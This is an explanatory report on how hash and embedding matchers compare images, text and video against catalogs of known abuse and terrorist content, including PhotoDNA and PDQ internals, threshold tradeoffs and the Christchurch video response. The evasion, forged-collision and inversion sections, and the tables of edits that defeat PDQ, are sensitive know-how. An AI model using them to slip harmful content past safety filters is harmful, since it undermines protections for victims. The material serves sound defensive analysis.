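# Matching AI outputs against catalogs of known harmful content, and how matching is evaded or spoofed

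## How a matcher compares new content with a catalog

Content matching finds harmful material by comparing new items with an organization's catalog of items already judged harmful. A program called the matcher flags a new image, text or genetic sequence when it is close enough to a catalog entry. Catalogs exist for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Catalogs usually store hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, rather than the items themselves. Hashes take up less space, are faster to search, and let the operator avoid keeping images that are illegal to possess.

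Platforms like the method because a moderator rules on an image once, and the matcher applies the ruling to later copies. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Facebook that checked billions of images a day against a database of hundreds of millions. Matching can also be updated faster than a classifier, a trained model that judges whether content belongs to a harmful category, because adding a hash takes less time than retraining a model. However, matching can only find content that somebody has already identified, which *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, treats as a basic property of hashing.

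For any type of content, a matcher reduces the new item to a fingerprint and measures the fingerprint's distance from the entries in the catalog. If the distance is within a threshold, the matcher triggers an action.

Ofcom explains image fingerprints with a simplified example. A program converts a photograph to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the brightness inside each square, then writes a 1 for every square brighter than the overall average and a 0 for every darker one. The result is a 25-bit string, 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Working image hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ measure subtler features and produce longer strings, but the idea is the same. Measuring the distance from each new hash to every catalog entry would be slow at Facebook's volume, so the company used an approximate search that goes almost directly to the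 nearest entries.

After a match, a service can block the item, hold it for a human reviewer or report it to an authority, depending on policy. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which deal with intimate images, let a provider remove matched content immediately if it has enough confidence in its matcher, and otherwise call for review. They are stricter about unverified hashes, which nobody had confirmed as abusive when they entered the database. The first time content matches one of these, the provider should review it before treating it as illegal.

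### What counts as the same

How well a matcher works depends on how much the new item differs from the cataloged one. Douze and colleagues sort pairs of images into nested levels of similarity, from narrowest to broadest: bit-for-bit identical files, near-exact duplicates, edited copies, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same category of object. The rest of this report uses a simpler scale of four degrees, which also fits text.

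| Degree | In images | In text | What can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same file, or the same picture re-saved with no visible change | The same passage, word for word | A cryptographic hash if every bit agrees, otherwise a perceptual hash |
| Edited copy | A crop, a screenshot, a caption laid over the picture | The passage with some words swapped | A perceptual hash for images, an embedding for text |
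| Paraphrase | The same scene or person in a newly generated picture | The same content in new words | An embedding, with less certainty |
| New item of the same kind | A different picture of the same category | A different text that serves the same purpose | A classifier |

A cryptographic hash changes completely when one bit of the file changes, which is called the avalanche effect. Two files therefore match only if they are identical. This method misses a copy of a picture with one altered pixel, but it almost never produces a false match. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation under end-to-end encryption, estimates that at WhatsApp's volume of images, the expected wait for one false match is longer than the age of the universe.

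A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. It records a pattern of light, dark and edges, but not what the picture shows, so matching depends on the general look of the whole image. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text or an image, so that items with similar meanings have embeddings close together. Two sentences with no words in common can have neighboring embeddings if they mean the same thing. This can also be a problem, because a news report about a crime may lie near a text that promotes it. Embeddings and perceptual hashes overlap as categories. Neural networks compute some newer image hashes, and *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows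 its fingerprints to be either bit strings or continuous embeddings.

These methods detect a new item of the same kind as those in the catalog only by luck if it isn't a copy of one. A classifier can detect such an item without an earlier copy, but it makes errors of its own. *SoK* found some evidence that machine-learning classifiers raise false alarms more often than perceptual matching does, but left open whether this holds for the best classifiers.

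### The matching rule

Sun and colleagues write the comparison as a single rule:

M(r, q) = 1 if s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here r is the reference item in the catalog and q is the query, the new item. The function f computes the fingerprint, s scores how similar two fingerprints are, and τ (tau) is the matching threshold. A result of 1 means a match, and the matcher flags q if any entry in the catalog gives a 1. Many systems measure distance instead of similarity, so a match requires a distance no larger than some limit T.

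Strings of bits are usually compared by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. If an edit to a picture changes the first block of Ofcom's 25-bit hash from 01000 to 01001 and the last block from 11011 to 11111, the Hamming distance is 2. The similarity, the share of bits that agree, is 23/25, or 0.92. The edited picture therefore matches at a threshold of τ = 0.90 but not at τ = 0.95.

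Matchers commonly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as vectors and compares their directions, ignoring their lengths. It is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is zero, so the similarity is also zero. The same calculation applies to real embeddings, which have far more than two entries.

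### Thresholds and false matches

A looser threshold catches more edited copies but also flags more innocent items. Recall and precision measure this tradeoff. Recall is the share of true copies that the matcher catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Loosening the match threshold to catch more altered copies can sharply increase false matches. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) built a mock catalog of 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public research collection, and compared 500,000 other ImageNet photographs with it. They applied the resulting error rates to the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017. When PDQ hashes could differ in up to 70 of their 256 bits and still match, they estimated that about 1 million images a day would be wrongly flagged. The estimate rose to 130 million at 85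 bits and 1.6 billion at 90 bits, more than a third of all images shared. These totals are rough because ImageNet photographs are a poor substitute for private messages, but allowing 20 more bits to differ raised the estimate roughly a thousandfold.

*SoK* gives a much lower estimate for the same 4.5 billion images, about 135 false matches a day. It uses the lowest false-match rate its authors knew of for any perceptual hash, 3 in 100 million. The estimates of 135 and a million contradict each other less than they seem to, because a false-match rate applies only to a particular combination of hash, threshold and catalog. A rate quoted without all three is of little use.

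Even a matcher with a very low false-match rate can raise mostly wrong flags, because harmful items are rare. Suppose an AI service produces 100 million outputs a day, of which 50 are copies of cataloged items. The matcher catches 90% of the copies and wrongly matches one innocent output in a million. It then raises 45 correct flags and about 100 false ones each day, so only about 31% of its flags are correct.

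Improving recall barely raises precision, which would be only 33% even if the matcher caught all 50 copies. Cutting the false-match rate to one in 10 million would raise precision to 82%, or to about 78% if the tighter threshold also reduced recall to 70%. This is why Douze and colleagues say that copy detection in practice runs at high precision and low recall. As a system moves from the laboratory to production, false positives increase much faster than misses, so the only workable approach is to act only on high-confidence matches.

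A larger catalog also produces more false matches. If each entry falsely matches an innocent item with probability ε, and the entries err independently, a catalog of n entries does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When this probability is small, it is close to nε, so doubling the catalog roughly doubles the false matches. Jain and colleagues saw roughly this pattern. With PDQ at their tightest threshold, the false-match rate was about 0.02% for 100,000 entries and 0.11% for 500,000. They also cite a catalog of 47.2 million entries at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of CSAM. At the same error rate per entry, a catalog of that size would flag about one innocent image in ten. That would be impractical, so such a large catalog needs a far stricter threshold, which makes the matcher less tolerant of edits. *Needle In A Haystack,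 Fast* (2022), a benchmark that compared classical hashes with neural methods, also found that performance fell as the database grew.

No single threshold suits every service, and Ofcom's draft code does not prescribe one. Under the code, providers should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, considering how common the abusive content is on their service, what share of flags are false and how well they catch the false ones. They should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of it. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* adds that the amount of human review should depend on documented performance, and that one circumstance to consider is whether the matcher is set to favor recall.

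### Where a matcher sits in an AI service

An AI company can run a matcher on training data before a model learns from it, on the files and text that users upload, and on the model's outputs before anyone receives them. The matcher applies the same rule in each case, but the consequences of a mistake differ.

Amazon's scanning of training data is the clearest public case. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon said it checks public web data for known CSAM before building its models. In 2025 it removed 1,098,047 possible instances and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, a precision of about 0.4%, which is far worse than in the example above. Amazon retracted the other reports as false positives. The low precision was largely Amazon's choice. A spokesperson said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's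 *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

That choice is easy to defend for cleaning a training set, because a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless web pictures, while leaving in a few thousand abusive ones could do real damage. It is much harder to defend as a basis for reports to a child-protection body, because every false report takes up room in a queue meant for real ones. The reports came from the same loose matches as the removals, and those matches contained too many errors for reporting.

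The episode also confused the public about what the matches were. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law at Stanford University, points out that companies filed nearly half a million reports with a "Generative AI" box ticked in the first half of 2025, but at least 78% of them were Amazon's hash matches with known pictures of real victims and involved no AI-generated abuse images.

User uploads to an AI service pose much the same problem as uploads to a social network. People re-share old material, some of them edit it first, and a wrong flag can lead to an innocent person losing an account. Outputs are different because a generative model mostly produces new items. True copies will be rare among them, so a larger share of flags will be wrong. Much of what an operator would want to stop will also be, at most, a paraphrase of something in the catalog. Matching can still help once somebody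 has found a generated image and added its hash to a catalog. Ofcom's draft code applies to services where people generate, upload or share images, and Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) lists explicit deepfakes among the things that matching should detect.

### Evasion, forged collisions and inversion

People also cause these errors on purpose. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) sorts the attacks into three groups by aim.

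Evasion means changing a cataloged item so that it stays recognizable or useful but no longer matches. In the notation above, M(r, q) is 1 before the change and 0 after it. The attacker needs the item and usually a way to tell how the fingerprint responds to changes.

In a forged collision, an attacker alters a harmless item until it matches an unrelated catalog entry. Collisions can also happen naturally, when two unrelated pictures have the same hash. A forger may want to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, or to frame someone by sending them an innocent-looking picture that triggers a report. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls forging a collision "triggering" and evasion "escaping", and notes that the forger needs a hash from the catalog but not the picture behind it. Ofcom describes a variant in which someone gets a doctored item into the catalog so that it will later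 match a chosen, legitimate picture.

Inversion means recovering information about the original item from its hash. A perceptual hash has to preserve some information about a picture to work, so some information can leak. Ofcom says that full recovery is not possible, but that an attacker may be able to compute candidate images, some of which resemble the original. If the catalog contains abuse images, any usable reconstruction would harm the victims again. Twenning and colleagues call that prospect disastrous, though the reconstructions they reviewed were blurry, and they doubt that anyone could identify a person from one.

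Human review can help against forged collisions, but not against evasion or inversion. A reviewer who opens a forged collision sees a harmless picture and can dismiss it, unless the forger has sent more than the staff can open. An item that evades the matcher never reaches a reviewer. Inversion happens outside the service, wherever the attacker has a hash to work on.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can learn about the matcher. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, which for Sun and colleagues includes the fingerprint function, the similarity score, the threshold and any defense built on top. In a black-box attack, the matcher's inner workings are hidden, but what the attacker can still observe varies widely. The black-box attacker in Jain and colleagues' experiments can submit as many images as necessary and read the hash of each one, which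 is a reasonable assumption when the hashing runs on the attacker's own phone. When the matcher runs on a company's server, a user may learn only whether an upload went through. Douze and colleagues observe that even this helps someone who can adjust a file and try again. A black-box attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could observe.

Many operators keep the hash function and the catalog secret, with good reason. Ofcom considers secrecy effective against a good part of the published attacks, and in 2022 it also saw little evidence on whether attacks that worked in the laboratory would scale to systems in use. But secrecy can also make matching less accurate, because outside researchers who could examine a hash function might find natural collisions and misses that its owners had overlooked. Outside scrutiny would also give users better grounds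 for trusting the result.

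## PhotoDNA and PDQ: finding known child abuse images

Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are the standard perceptual hashes for finding copies of known child abuse images. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid and lets police forces and child-protection groups use it for free. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, quote a 2023 European Commission report that calls PhotoDNA the most widely used tool, with over 150 organizations using it.

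PhotoDNA is free, but users must sign a license before they receive the code, and Microsoft largely limits its use to organizations that deal directly with CSAM. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, call it "unquestionably effective" in child protection but regret that other branches of policing get little use from it. They add that whenever police software fails to recognize a slightly altered copy, somebody has to look at the picture again, which better matching would make less common. They conservatively estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

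Facebook, as Meta was then called, released PDQ as open-source software in August 2019, with a companion hash for video. In the company's announcement, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, Davis and Rosen (2019) said that smaller developers and nonprofits could now identify abusive content and share hashes more easily. Facebook wrote PDQ from scratch but borrowed much of its design from pHash, an older open-source hash. Dalins and colleagues had the software running in less than twenty minutes.

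PDQ is used alongside PhotoDNA. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared database of terrorist content, stores both kinds of hash as well as cryptographic hashes, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023). A matcher cannot compare a PhotoDNA hash with a PDQ hash, so a database whose members use different tools needs several hashes for each item.

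### Who keeps the catalogs

Child-safety organizations, such as NCMEC in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, compile the catalogs of abuse images and share the hashes with companies. The IWF also offers small businesses a ready-made matcher called *Image Intercept*. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-protection software, was a partner with NCMEC at the hackathon where Facebook released PDQ. The catalogs were scattered, and one project at the hackathon was a prototype that would let NCMEC's case-management system search other nonprofits' databases for known hashes. In 2021, Jain and colleagues cited a count of 47.2 million entries at NCMEC.

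A hash counts as verified only after a person has looked at the picture and confirmed that it is illegal. The companies that receive the hash cannot repeat this check. As Twenning and colleagues point out, the catalog's keeper does not share the picture and nobody can recover it from the hash, so companies have to trust that the catalog contains only illegal images. A mistaken entry does more damage than an ordinary false match, because every service that uses the catalog will flag every copy of the innocent picture. Tightening the match threshold will not help, since those copies match the entry exactly.

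### How PhotoDNA computes a hash

Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, so outsiders have pieced it together from talks, papers and leaked code. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) gives the following account.

The program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, and divides the result into a six-by-six grid of blocks. Each block is six pixels wide and overlaps the next by two, so six blocks span the 26 pixels.

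Inside each block, the program measures gradients, which are changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. It adds up the increases and decreases separately in the horizontal and vertical directions, which gives four sums per block. It stores each sum as a number from 0 to 255, recording anything larger as 255.

Each of the 36 blocks produces four numbers, for a total of 144. Each number takes one byte, or eight bits, so the hash is 1,152 bits long. Descriptions of PhotoDNA as a 144-bit hash are wrong because 144 is the number of bytes.

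Matchers usually compare two PhotoDNA hashes by Euclidean distance. They square the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, add up the squares and take the square root. If an edit changes all 144 numbers by 10, the distance is √(144 × 100) = 120. Steinebach knows of no official threshold for a match, so each user has to choose one.

Because the hash records only differences in brightness, it ignores much of what a viewer sees. Making a whole picture slightly lighter changes every pixel by the same amount, so those differences stay the same. The hash also discards almost all color information. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs agree with PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images, and found that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's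 red, green and blue values. A red area and a blue area with the same sum therefore affect the hash in the same way.

### How PDQ computes a hash

PDQ also begins by reducing the picture to its brightness and shrinking it, in this case to 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples. Apart from a constant factor, the weight of the pattern with u half-waves across the picture and v half-waves down it is

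w(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128),

where p(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 63.

The program keeps a 16-by-16 block of weights for the broad patterns and discards the rest, because finer patterns contribute little to how a picture looks. It finds the median of these 256 weights, then writes a 1 for each weight above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The result is a 256-bit hash, less than a quarter of PhotoDNA's length.

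Comparing weights with their median makes the hash insensitive to contrast. Doubling the contrast doubles both the weights and the median, so every bit stays the same. A uniform change in brightness affects only the weight for u = v = 0. Compression mostly damages fine detail, which PDQ discards.

The median also splits the bits of a normal picture's hash into 128 ones and 128 zeros, so two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits. When Dalins and colleagues converted police images to other file formats, they saw distances of 0 and 2 bits but never 1.

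This fails for a nearly blank picture because its weights are all close to zero, so tiny variations decide the bits. PDQ therefore gives each picture a quality score, roughly proportional to the number of features in it, which lets an operator set aside pictures too uniform to match reliably.

A diagram from Facebook's technical paper, reproduced in Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, classes PhotoDNA and PDQ as "syntactic" methods, which fall between exact hashes and machine-learning methods that compare content.

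### Why chance does not explain false matches

The usual advice for PDQ is to treat two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in at most 31 of the 256 bits. Dalins and colleagues used a limit of 30, which gives the same matches when all distances are even.

Suppose that the hashes of two unrelated pictures were independent strings of fair bits, as if somebody had tossed a coin for each one. They would differ in 128 places on average. The probability that they differ in 31 or fewer is

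P = [(256 choose 0) + (256 choose 1) + … + (256 choose 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻³⁷.

At that rate, a service comparing 4.5 billion images a day with a catalog of 47.2 million entries would take more than 10¹⁷ years to produce one false match.

Real pictures produce far more false matches than the coin-toss model predicts. At the 70-bit threshold in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the model predicts about 60 false matches a day at WhatsApp's volume, but they estimated about a million a day from measured error rates.

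The model fails because photographs resemble one another. Many have a bright subject in the middle, or a head and shoulders against a plain wall. Dalins and colleagues averaged each bit of the PDQ hash over several collections and found that some bits were biased towards 1 or 0, particularly among the abuse images. The bias was weaker when they combined the collections, which suggests that each genre has its own typical compositions. PhotoDNA hashes are uneven too. Steinebach computed them for 160,000 ordinary photographs and found an average value of about 64, where evenly spread values would average 127.5. Values from the middle of the picture tended to be higher than those from the edges. The hashes are therefore concentrated in a small part of the available space, so two of them are much more likely to be close than if they were spread evenly.

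Different pictures can have the same PhotoDNA hash if they are very simple. Steinebach drew nine images of plain shapes and lines, and two pairs that differed only in shade had identical hashes. A picture in one solid color has no gradients, so its hash should be all zeros whatever the color.

Pictures made from a shared template cause more trouble in practice. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested PDQ and twenty other image fingerprints on a catalog of 98,985 product photographs. Most of the false matches came from near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones or the same ring with another stone. For their main test, they removed these near-copies, and PDQ found 49.5% of edited copies while wrongly matching about 1% of unregistered pictures. When they left the near-copies in, keeping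 false matches at 1% required a much stricter threshold, and PDQ found only 21.4% of edited copies.

PDQ hardly ever matched different photographs of the same product. The innocent pictures most at risk of falsely matching an entry in a catalog of abuse images are therefore those with the same simple composition as the entry, regardless of their subject.

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that many normal edits change less than 10% of a hash's bits, while most pairs of distinct images differ in more than 30%. For PDQ, those limits are about 26 and 77 bits. The 31-bit threshold is just above the first, which leaves some room for normal edits, and far below the second.

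### Published false-match rates

The best-known error rates for PhotoDNA are extremely low, and nobody has properly explained where they come from. The European Commission's 2023 report puts the false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that number to a 2019 report by Farid, which gives no method for it. Steinebach mentions a study in which NCMEC claimed fewer than one false positive in a trillion, and fewer than 2% of true copies missed. He advises caution because the false positive figure may be partly a mathematical assumption. PhotoDNA's users did most of the other evaluations and have not published them.

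The figure of 1 in 50 billion is also ambiguous, because the Commission did not say what the 50 billion counts. If it counts images scanned, a service that handles 4.5 billion images a day, as WhatsApp does, would get a false match about every eleven days. If it counts comparisons between an image and a catalog entry, the same service using a catalog of 47.2 million entries would wrongly flag about one image in a thousand, or more than four million a day.

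Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for false matches among unedited photographs from two public collections, one without people and one of celebrity faces. They searched for pairs of pictures that look different but have nearly the same PhotoDNA hash. They found the first pairs after hashing about 25,000 to 131,000 pictures, depending on the threshold.

Since n pictures form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, those numbers correspond to between about 300 million and 9 billion comparisons, and even the upper figure is well below 50 billion. A first occurrence gives only a rough estimate of a rate, and near-matches are more likely among celebrity portraits because they share a composition. Still, people send each other many portraits. The result applies to the version of PhotoDNA now in use, and the researchers have been discussing the shortcomings with Microsoft.

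Services using PhotoDNA can still limit false alarms by choosing a strict threshold and having people review the matches.

### Which ordinary edits the hashes survive

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten Australian investigations. Police had reviewed every image by hand. The researchers edited each image in several ways and counted two hashes as a match if they differed by 30 bits or fewer. Changing the file format had almost no effect, with nearly 95% of the converted images keeping exactly the same hash. Adding a word in the corner usually changed fewer than 10 bits. A large opaque logo changed the hash much more.

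Shrinking a picture affected matching only when the result was small. Thumbnails 256 pixels long almost always matched, as did most at 128 pixels, but many at 64 pixels did not, and 32-pixel thumbnails matched unreliably.

Kazempourradi and colleagues applied 35 edits to 2,000 product photographs and searched their catalog for the originals. Their percentages in the table below show how often the original ranked first in the search results, before any threshold was applied. A score of zero therefore means loosening the threshold would not have made the original the best match.

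| Edit | How often PDQ found the original | Study |
|---|---|---|
| New file format | 99.96% | Dalins and colleagues |
| Compression, resizing, changes in brightness or contrast | Almost always | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Opaque logo, a quarter as wide as the picture's shorter side | Just under half | Dalins and colleagues |
| Central crop that keeps 70% of each side | 0% | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
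| Rotation by 15 degrees | 0% | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Mirroring or a quarter turn | Only if the matcher also tries other orientations | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Picture placed in a screenshot, or at half size on another photograph | 0% | Kazempourradi and colleagues |

A wide border also defeated PDQ. The only hash in the benchmark that withstood that edit trims plain borders before hashing the image.

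Both algorithms fail to match cropped images because they depend on where things are in the picture. The program stretches what remains after cropping to fill the same small square, which moves every edge. Dalins and colleagues found that removing less than 5% of an image could push the distance between its PDQ hash and the original's past the matching threshold. After a loss of about 20%, the distances were close to those between unrelated pictures.

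A person immediately recognizes a mirrored picture, but PDQ does not match it to the original. Reversing a picture from left to right changes the sign of w(u, v) only when u is odd, which is the case for half of the 256 weights. Because the median is normally close to zero, about 128 bits flip, which is the distance expected between two unrelated pictures.

A flip or a quarter turn only rearranges the weights or changes their signs, so the program can compute the hashes of all eight orientations from a single transform and check for mirrored pictures with little extra computation. When Kazempourradi and colleagues compared all eight, PDQ's detection rate over the whole set of edits rose from 49.5% to 54.6% with no loss of precision. Dalins and colleagues found the extra hashes less useful because they tried them on crops and on rotations by arbitrary angles. The closest hash was still about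 57 bits away on average, and a threshold loose enough to accept it would have let in many more false matches.

PhotoDNA has similar strengths and weaknesses, though the evidence on it is thinner. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, shrunk to 400 pixels on the longer side. Resizing and the strength of compression made little difference. At a threshold of 75, PhotoDNA matched 75.8% of lightly compressed copies and 75.3% of heavily compressed ones. But it withstood only very small crops, despite its reputation for withstanding cropping. When Steinebach cut four rows of pixels from the top and four columns from the left, only 3.2% of copies still matched at that threshold, and with nine of each removed, none did. Matching those reliably required a threshold of between 225 and 250, which would also raise the risk of false matches.

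PDQ misses cropped or rotated copies of an image, whatever the reason for the edit. Its designers built it for changes that are not "adversarial", which excludes crops and rotations, and Dalins and colleagues agree that these edits should reasonably count as attempts to avoid detection. That classification seems too broad, because people also crop photographs to improve them, add borders to fit a template and share screenshots because it is easier than saving a file. Deliberate attacks, which can defeat a hash with changes that are hard to see, are a separate weakness.

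Neural networks trained to detect copies handle crops better than PDQ. One found 98% of the originals after the central crop that reduced PDQ to zero. The best network in the benchmark detected 75.5% of all edited copies, but only 18% of the pictures placed in screenshots. The networks' fingerprints are at least 32 times as long as PDQ's, except for one compact design that performed much worse. Changing to a new method would be slow because nobody can convert a PDQ or PhotoDNA hash into another kind, so the catalog keepers would have to hash the original images again.

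## The Christchurch video of 2019 and its edited copies

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. People then copied, filmed, cut and re-posted the video so widely that it became the largest public test of how well matching detects copies edited by ordinary users.

Matching could not catch the video at first because nobody had cataloged it. Facebook's classifiers missed it too. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, a post by Rosen, Facebook's vice president for product management, explains that a classifier needs thousands of examples and that footage of this kind is rare. Such footage also looks a lot like streamed video games, so a more sensitive classifier could have overwhelmed reviewers with harmless clips.

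The broadcast lasted 17 minutes, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook hashed the original so that its matcher could remove visually similar uploads automatically, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019).

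### How many copies got past the upload check

In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and removed roughly 300,000 after they had appeared on the site. The share that got past the upload check was therefore about

300,000 / (1,200,000 + 300,000) = 0.20,

or one copy in five.

This share counts only the copies that Facebook eventually found, so it is not the matcher's miss rate. If another x copies stayed up unnoticed, the true share was (300,000 + x) / (1,500,000 + x). With 100,000 unnoticed copies it would be 25%, and with 500,000 it would be 40%.

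Repeated attempts also inflate the share of copies blocked. Rosen describes a core group who kept uploading edited versions to defeat detection, and each blocked attempt counts toward the 1.2 million. If each blocked user had tried the same file twice, Facebook would have stopped only 600,000 separate files, and the 300,000 that got through would be a third of the total.

However, users may have uploaded some of those 300,000 copies before Facebook had hashed any version of the video. Any such copies count as failures of the upload check, even though no matcher could have caught them.

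Facebook gave view counts only for the original, so the number of people who saw the 300,000 copies is unknown. Neither post gives a number for innocent videos blocked by mistake. Facebook banned every copy, including short segments in news reports and posts that condemned the attack. This made matching easier because the matcher did not have to distinguish propaganda from journalism.

Copies were still circulating on Facebook and Instagram almost seven weeks after the attack, and some had been there since the day it happened, according to CNN's *Seven weeks later, videos of New Zealand attack still circulating on Facebook*. Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, told CNN that Facebook's hashing did not work as it should. The oldest copies show a limit of checking videos only when they are uploaded. A copy that gets through stays up until somebody reports it or the company compares its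 existing posts with the updated catalog.

### How a matcher compares videos

The simplest video matcher takes frames from a video at regular intervals and computes an image hash, such as PDQ, for each one. It then counts how many of these hashes are close to those of a cataloged video.

Hashing one frame per second produces 1,020 hashes for a 17-minute video and 60 for a one-minute excerpt. If all 60 match, they cover the whole excerpt but only 6% of the original, so a matcher that requires most of the original to be present will miss the excerpt. Measuring the share of the new video that matches would catch it, but a three-minute television report containing 20 seconds of the footage would score only 11%. A threshold low enough to catch the report would also catch unrelated videos that share a title sequence or a few seconds of stock footage.

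Another method computes a single fingerprint for the whole clip. Facebook's video hash, which the company released alongside PDQ five months after the attack, takes the numbers that PDQ computes for each frame before turning them into bits. It averages them over time:

v = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

where xₜ is the list of numbers for frame t. The program also computes averages in which the weight of each frame rises and falls over the course of the clip, so that the fingerprint reflects the order of the scenes.

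A whole-clip fingerprint is quick to compare, but it matches excerpts poorly. Suppose two numbers describe each frame, and a video has two scenes of equal length, the first with the values (1, 0) and the second with the values (0, 1). The video's average is (0.5, 0.5), while an excerpt of only the second scene averages (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two averages is about 0.71, even though every frame of the excerpt comes from the original.

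A video can also be matched by its sound. An audio matcher divides the soundtrack into short slices, records which frequencies are strongest in each, and searches its catalog for the same sequence. Because it ignores the picture, cropping the video or adding a caption doesn't affect the match. It fails when someone replaces the soundtrack or talks over it, and it can wrongly match an innocent video that contains the same song.

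### Why the matcher missed re-filmed and re-cut copies

Much of the editing that defeated Facebook's matcher did so by accident. Rosen says people filmed a television or computer screen with their phones, or recorded their own screens, and sent the recordings to friends. Websites re-cut and re-recorded the video to attract visitors. Some people shared it to promote the attack, and others out of curiosity or to denounce it.

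Filming a screen, recording it with software, cropping the video and overlaying a banner all change the layout of the frame. A phone held in front of a television records the edge of the set, some of the room and a slightly tilted image. A screen recording may include the browser around the video, and many of the copies on Facebook showed the same bookmarks toolbar as the copy posted on 8chan. Hashes that depend on the layout of the frame do badly on such changes, as PDQ's failure on cropped pictures and screenshots showed. Hashing more frames does not help when the same toolbar appears in all of them.

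Copies often keep the original soundtrack because a phone filming a screen also records the sound. During the response, Facebook began using an experimental audio matcher to find copies that had the same sound but looked too different for its video matcher to detect. Neither post includes the number of copies found this way.

Commercial matchers later combined both routes. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organization, used software from the company Pex to trace videos of several attacks, including the 2022 attack in Buffalo, New York. The software searches more than 20 social media platforms for copies of a video or its audio, and can match a sample as short as one second. Researchers can take their time investigating a doubtful match, but an upload check has to decide at once, and a very short sample gives it little evidence.

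### Adding each variant to the catalog

When Facebook found a version that its matcher had missed, such as a screen recording or re-cut, it could hash that version too. The new hash then matched further copies of it, including lightly edited ones. Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct variants in total.

Adding entries to the catalog is a better fix than loosening the match threshold. If a catalog already holds 100,000 entries, another 800 should raise its false matches by about 1%. Loosening the threshold enough to match a re-filmed copy would raise them much more, as Jain and colleagues' estimates for still images suggest.

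Matching can block a variant only after somebody has found it. If Facebook had cataloged every variant as soon as one copy appeared, and each entry had caught all later copies, only about 800 copies would have got through. The actual number was around 300,000, or roughly 375 for each variant. Part of the difference must come from the time it took to find and hash new variants, although Facebook's figures do not separate this delay from other causes. Facebook also looked for the video on other social networks, which gave it a chance to catalog a variant before anyone uploaded it to Facebook.

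The repair worked as well as it did because people copied the same versions many times. With 1.5 million copies and 800 variants, each variant accounted for almost 1,900 copies on average.

### The shared database

Facebook shared hashes of the 800 variants with other companies through the database of GIFCT, the industry's counter-terrorism forum. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had announced the database in 2016. The forum began in 2017, under pressure from European and American governments after a series of attacks, according to Manila Bulletin's *Tech consortium flags more than 800 versions of New Zealand attack video*.

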